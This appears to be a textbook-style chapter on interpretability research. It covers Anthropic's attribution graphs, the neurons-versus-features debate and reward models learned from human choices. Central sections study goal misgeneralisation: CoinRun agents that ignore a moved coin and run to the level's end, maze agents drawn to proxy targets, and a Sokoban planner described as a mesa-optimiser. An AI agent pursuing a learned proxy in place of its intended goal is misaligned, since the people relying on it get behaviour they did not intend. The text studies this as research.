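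Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them. Training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with few features. Many features match recognisable concepts, such as Texas.

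*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's method, uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, rather than rebuilding what it reads. The features can therefore stand in for the MLPs, which gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret than the original.

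For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a test on a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement and original models predicted the same next token half the time. The test included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

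### Building the graph and cutting it down

A replacement that is wrong half of the time can't reliably explain any particular answer, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activity, at their values in the original model. With these corrections, the outputs match the original exactly on that prompt.

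The attribution graph shows how the parts of this corrected model affect one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t is

s's activation × the weight from s to t

Because everything between features is now linear, the values of the edges entering a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a Texas feature, 1 × 2 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is then 4.5. This is gradient times input, the method from the section on heat maps. It is exact here because the non-linear parts of the network are held fixed.

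The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the team ignores the edges' signs and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the Texas feature supplies 3/5.5, or about 55%, of the "say Austin" feature's input. If "say Austin" supplies 80% of the input to the output "Austin", the influence of Texas along this path is 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. Adding up the influence along all paths from a node to the output gives the node's total influence, and the team removes the nodes and edges with the least influence.

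With the default settings, this usually removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. A person then labels the remaining features by reading texts in which they are active, and groups features that play similar roles. The diagrams in the papers show these hand-made groups.

### Replacing Texas with California

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

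The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited a group of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals.

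They then ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and noted which features represented California. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but in some cases only with stronger activation.

The swap is good evidence for the two-step route. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with another state in the middle of the computation should not produce the other state's capital. The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from the two steps and how much from the memorised shortcut.

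The edits' effects on other features are weaker evidence than their effects on the model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the editing method guarantees that some of the effects on features agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also say they typically try an edit at several layers and use the version with the largest effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring any results, so they could not adjust their interpretation afterwards.

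The strength of an edit can also change its effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single list of numbers that, when added to the activity of common language models, steers them towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two such lists each worked when added alone, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated task. Hewitt concludes that researchers should not assume that a direction in a network's activity stands for one concept. Hewitt trained the lists to behave this way, so they don't show that the California features do. Random edits would also be unlikely to produce a prediction as specific as "Sacramento".

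A medical example gave a similar result. The team described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check. Its answer was visual disturbances, a sign of the dangerous pregnancy complication pre-eclampsia. Features for pre-eclampsia were active although the prompt never named the condition. When the team inhibited these features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite. That symptom fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, a diagnosis whose features had also been active.

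### When the graph misses the answer

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the team says even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason. They affect other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. In one test, the model refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

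Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to a particular word. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention went to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on option B but didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

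The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one may be what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. So the model names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to name one for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the team activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model made up a sport. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph leaves them out.

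Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Researchers therefore have to group features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. In the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The differences grew much larger over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain, which needs its own test. The free software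 *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers build such graphs and run the interventions if someone has already trained transcoders for the model.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens.

In the graph, one path estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

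Interventions mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The team warns against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The model's own account is partly right, since both versions add 6 and 9. But the model gets the tens digit by combining a rough estimate with the last digit, not by carrying. Its explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful, in the terms of the first section. The team checked that the same features were active when the prompt included the request for an explanation, so the model had not switched methods. They suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits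 that add come from a separate process.

A single addition example can't show how often models explain themselves incorrectly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that models can describe and reason flexibly with some of their internal content, but that much more of their processing is automatic. If this is right, a model may be able to report an intermediate conclusion accurately without being able to describe how it adds numbers.

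The addition features also show how easily a label can be wrong. Judging from ordinary texts alone, the researchers had thought the "6 + 9" feature detected sums ending in 5. But it was also active where no sum was visible, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, the year before it was founded, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with its "9 + 9" counterpart changed the prediction to 1998. The team could check a label for an addition feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but no such exhaustive check is possible for a concept such as refusal.

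### The dispute over neurons and features

All of this work assumes that neurons are the wrong units. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish this view but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it is mostly mistaken.

Some evidence supported the older view. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study of a small language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project from the same year that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the 2025 tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features also did much better than strongly active neurons on every measure.

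But learned features are only an approximation, and the error nodes contain what they miss. On common summary measures, a sparse autoencoder trained on a network with random weights can score much like one trained on a real network, so a good score does not prove that the features reflect anything the network learned.

Cammarata's case starts with Inception-V1, the image classifier from the previous section, whose last layer had seemed hopelessly mixed. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the best-known mixed neuron, which responds to cats and cars, simply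 detects a V shape that both share.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, but someone who saw only the neuron after training might count two.

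A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour is better evidence than a count of the neuron's jobs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.

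The comparison with random text is an easy test. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would lose little accuracy. The simulation is harder because it requires predicting how active the neuron is on each token.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That suggests a few neurons do most of the work on any token. An anonymous critic, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. This is the result for Google's Gemma 3 family:

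| | Smallest model (270 million parameters) | Largest model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a much larger number, and the number matters more to anyone diagramming a computation. By comparison, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 235 features per token, though the models differ and its reconstruction was much less exact. The critic's measurements don't test whether each neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of that claim. According to the same post, earlier work by the research group Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

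Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, then found partial support for using neurons to interpret models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the two contexts are unrelated.

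In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

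Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that steering a model's behaviour with selected neurons works about as well as trained methods and needs no extra training.

The critics mostly dispute how much can be concluded from readable neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture, according to *Media Monitor*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center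 estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The Dallas answer depends on such a combination. Even if a model had one neuron for Texas and another for capitals, a researcher would still have to work out how they produce "Austin" together, and test that explanation with an experiment like the swap.

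## The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right end of the level. In 2020, Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a detailed explanation of a network they had trained to play it. One of the network's features detects coins and raises its estimate of its chances of success. Other researchers then moved the coin, and the same network ran past it to the end of the level.

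### Policy and value function

The network receives a picture of 64×64 pixels and has two kinds of output. The policy is a list of probabilities for nine actions, such as moving right or jumping, and the agent draws its next action at random with these probabilities. The value function estimates the reward still to come:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the current situation, rₜ is the reward t steps later, and γ, which is 0.999 for this agent, makes later rewards count for less. CoinRun gives a reward only for getting the coin. If we count that reward as 1 and the agent has a 99% chance of getting the coin in exactly 100 steps, the value is 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. So the value is roughly the chance of completing the level, reduced a little for the delay.

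The training algorithm uses the value function to judge actions. If the value rises from 0.80 to 0.90 after a jump, the jump went better than expected, and training makes similar jumps more likely. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. After training, the agent acts on the policy alone, so its actions need not match its value estimates.

### From a hidden layer to the value

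Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the activations of a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. They chose the third of five convolutional layers, where the features were easiest to interpret, and used a baseline in which every activation is zero. Each score is the activation multiplied by its average gradient as the activations increase from zero to their actual values. The sign of the score shows whether the activation raises or lowers the network's estimate of how well the agent will do.

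The layer has 32 channels, so the team grouped them with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. They sampled a few thousand pictures from the game and made a large table M of attribution scores, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel. The method approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones,

M ≈ W × H

in which no number is negative. Each row of H is a group of channels in fixed proportions, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. Because attribution scores can be negative, the team first separated the positive and negative parts. In practice, a single channel dominated most groups.

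The researchers labelled each group by looking at the patches of game pictures that activated it most. Activation maximisation produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers suspect that the network recognises the game's few objects by small configurations of pixels, a shortcut that behaves unpredictably on any picture from outside the game.

The labelled features explained some odd changes in the value. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's play.

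### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The team then tested two of the features by intervention. If v is a feature's direction among the 32 channels, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes everything along v and leaves the rest alone. They built this multiplication into the weights of the following layer, which made the network partly blind to the feature. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

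| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly had the effect expected from its label. Enemies can turn round, which makes the rise in collisions with enemies moving right less surprising. The network was not completely blind to buzzsaws after the edit. When the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit produced only about two fifths of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

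These edits are good evidence about buzzsaws and enemies because they changed what the agent did. The researchers did not report an edit for the coin feature. If a network blinded to coins had still completed its levels, that would have hinted that its policy did not depend on them.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained their own agents on levels with the coin at the far end, next to a wall, and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The team also ran Hilton's published network in the altered levels, and it behaved the same way. Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

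The coin had some influence on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated they would if it were invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common, and randomising it in more levels reduced the failure further.

This result bears on Hilton and colleagues' idea that features become interpretable when training is varied enough. They had trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels. With 100 levels, the agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged on average 20% of the features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The ratings were subjective, but interpretability clearly rose with the number of levels. Yet all those levels had the coin at the end, so training could produce an interpretable coin feature without giving the agent any reason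 to go to the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

An agent can also fail in new levels because it has lost its skills. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible rewards R
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over fixed rules d

A fixed rule maps what the agent observes to an action. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the assumption that it is pursuing some reward than under the assumption that it is following a fixed rule. The team tested this on simulated paths in a 20×20 grid, using −log p, which is lower for better explanations. An agent that walked to where the goal used to be scored 14.1 with rewards and 30 with fixed rules, so it was pursuing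 the wrong goal. An agent that had memorised a single route and otherwise wandered at random scored 72 with rewards and 69 with fixed rules, so it had lost its ability.

The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a more practical check. It scores agents on the suspected proxy goal as well as the intended one, and also tests them on levels where the two agree. An agent that does well on the proxy goal and on these levels, but misses the intended reward elsewhere, has kept its skills.

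### The value function and the far wall

Langosco's team also applied Hilton's attribution tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer got a positive score. One feature had previously detected coins, but now several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one complete run, the value estimate reacted far more strongly to the approaching end wall than to the coin.

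Hilton replied that a lower score for the coin could have two causes, because a score is an activation multiplied by an average gradient. Suppose the coin feature has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 0.02, which gives a score of 0.04. If the score falls to 0.01 in an altered level, the activation may have dropped to 0.5, which would mean the earlier layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place. The gradient may instead have dropped to 0.005, which would mean the later layers give the coin less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.

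The team had also chosen the features using the altered levels, so a coin feature with weak scores might have dropped out of the selection. The altered levels came from a newer version of the game without the two grey squares that show the agent's speed, so the coin's position was not the only change. And since labelling used the examples with the highest activations, a feature that responds only slightly to coins may still have coins in most of its examples.

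A direct comparison avoids most of these problems. Langosco and colleagues measured the agent's value estimate for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Their gradient maps loosely agreed with this result. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and the gradients' signs were hard to interpret, so the maps alone could not rule out that the coin also mattered.

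The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin normally stands. But the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Even a perfect explanation of the value function would therefore have given the wrong goal for the agent.

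### Why the coin looked like the goal

Hilton and colleagues said that the network used coins to compute its value, which may well have been true in the levels they studied. It doesn't follow that the agent would pursue a coin anywhere. The coin and the end wall appear together in every training level, so attribution in those levels can't show what the network would do if only one of them were there.

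A simplified value function illustrates the problem. Let c be the activation of a coin feature and w that of a wall feature, each 1 if the object is visible and 0 if not. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives these scores when both are visible:

| Value function | Coin's score | Wall's score | Value with both | Value with the coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 + 0.03c + 0.03w | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
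| 0.90 + 0.06cw | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the second function, a coin counts only if there is also a wall. The two functions have the same values and scores in every normal level and can differ only in levels where the coin is elsewhere. The second function is also consistent with the coin's score disappearing in the altered levels. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall, which fits the second function too, but a single incident is weak evidence.

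Hilton and colleagues had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and they used this correlation to explain why some scores had unexpected signs. If the value ought to rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. They did not test the agent on levels where the coin and the wall were separated.

### Claims about game agents that nobody tests

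In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers rarely run such tests. They collected from 11 papers 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They tested three such claims themselves, using versions of Atari games whose state they could change. Changing the state has an advantage over blurring or deleting pixels, because the result is still a picture that the game could produce.

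In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when they shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the new tunnel didn't stand out in the same way, so the map depended on where the tunnel was. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel, but it doesn't rule out aiming, because they measured saliency and not where the ball went.

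In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. The team fixed the score, reset it from time to time, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. So the agent did depend on the score, but the maps could not show how. The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. The team found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, even when it moved the enemies.

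Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but can't establish them. They recommend stating each claim in three parts: the objects that are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. For CoinRun, the claim would be "the coin is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise coins and steers towards them". The part about behaviour could be tested by moving the coin.

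### Redirecting a maze solver

Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese had always been within the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top right corner.

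The maze agent studied by Mini's team reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so "it wants to reach the corner" would be a poor description of its effective objective. A simple model using three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the walking distance, as if seeing cheese nearby drew the agent towards it. Mini's team describes the agent as having several goals that depend on the situation.

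About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. To test this, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the policy mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

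The team then chose a position in one of the 11 channels and set the activation there to a high value, changing only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This edit did not work for every position, and moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese.

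This is stronger evidence than attribution to a value function, because the edits changed where the agent went. It is less clear that they changed its goal. If the edited activations mark the cheese's position, the edits could have made the network register cheese in the wrong place without changing its goal of reaching cheese. Another result by Mini and colleagues fits this reading. They recorded how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted this difference as the agent played. The agent sought cheese much less, often as if it could not see any, but adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more.

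### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays the game well without a built-in planning procedure. Citing the work on Atari games, they avoided attribution maps because such maps can depend on subjective interpretation.

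They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would next leave it and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. The predictions formed connected routes across the board, which grew from the boxes and the targets until they met. The routes became more accurate when the team gave the network extra time before its first move.

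To check that the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added random vectors of similar size.

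| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In some cases the random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent. The difference is still large, especially in the last layer.

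Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network and found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels represent the plan, with one set of channels for each direction. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes did worse because they had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

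The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. Some weights extend the route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it. If two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

This account revealed a difference between the training reward and what the network had learned. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so an internal estimate of reward should be lower for longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the path channels does not reflect route length. The agent favours short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it usually follows the first complete connection. The team used this finding to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. In ordinary levels, such an agent would be indistinguishable from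 one whose objective is to save steps. This is an example of the general problem, covered in the next section, that behaviour does not determine a unique reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They have unusually detailed evidence of the search but less evidence about the goal, because both Sokoban studies mostly show how the agent reaches the targets. Neither study tried to separate the targets from a proxy, as the CoinRun experiment did by moving the coin.

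### Reading goals from agents in 2026

Replacing an agent's network with a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in an action, can make the agent's goal easier to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained such an agent in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but its rules showed that it had not learned the general goal of reaching the target and avoiding lava. After training on levels with varied positions, the tree solved those too and remained readable. The method works only for tasks that a small tree can handle.

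Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured goals by offering agents choices. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some of them with one target object first and another later. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and gave every object a score so that

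P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B and B scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had only one target at a time.

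Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using a simple model of how its attraction to each feature develops. In their experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze agent. Trained to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Researchers therefore can't rely on a general rule about colour and shape to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

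*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigated grids described in text. In one test, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games.

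The team also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. It recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but few details of the walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many errors came from an imprecise map of the grid and not from a different goal. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, across all moves, the reconstructed grid explained 82.5% and the real grid about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to reducing an imprecise position to a single square, and the fit improved when they allowed several.

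They also tried to redirect the model by replacing its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before it outputs its move. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the positions where the probe had decoded the map had no effect. The probe shows that information about the goal is present there, but it is still unknown whether the model uses it to choose its moves.

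## Reward models learned from human choices

CoinRun has a built-in reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They train a network called a reward model, which tends to give the preferred answers higher scores, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The chatbot's training objective is therefore a network that also needs explaining. Its scores depend partly on people's choices and partly on how it generalises beyond them.

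### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Brown and Young also used for their maze agents. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If option A scores 2 and option B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. Predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score changes none of them, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains.

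Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a person made. The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point more than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point less.

People compare answers only within a prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt would fit their choices equally well. The network may give a poem a score of 5 and a recipe a score of 3 even if they are equally good answers to their prompts, because no one chose between them.

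People's choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards unless one fixes how consistently people choose. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the rewards and the noise in people's choices by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, a 1-point difference in reward gives the same probabilities as a 10-point difference with ten times the noise.

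A single score per answer also hides disagreement. If half of the raters love answer A and the other half love answer B, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if no rater preferred either one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate a direction shared by the whole population from each user's own direction. Their method recovered individual preferences they had planted in artificial data, and they then applied it to two collections of real choices.

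Sometimes no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the raters' choices. As in the maze example, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. But raters who skim when they compare A with C might prefer A only 60% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uneven attention generally causes such conflicts, and that the best-fitting scores can then reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought. Scores that fit well can also mislead, because they can perfectly represent a habit of favouring short answers or familiar formats.

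### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from actions instead of choices between answers, by looking for one that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards fit the same policy. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. The early algorithms chose the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, a criterion that came from the researchers rather than the data.

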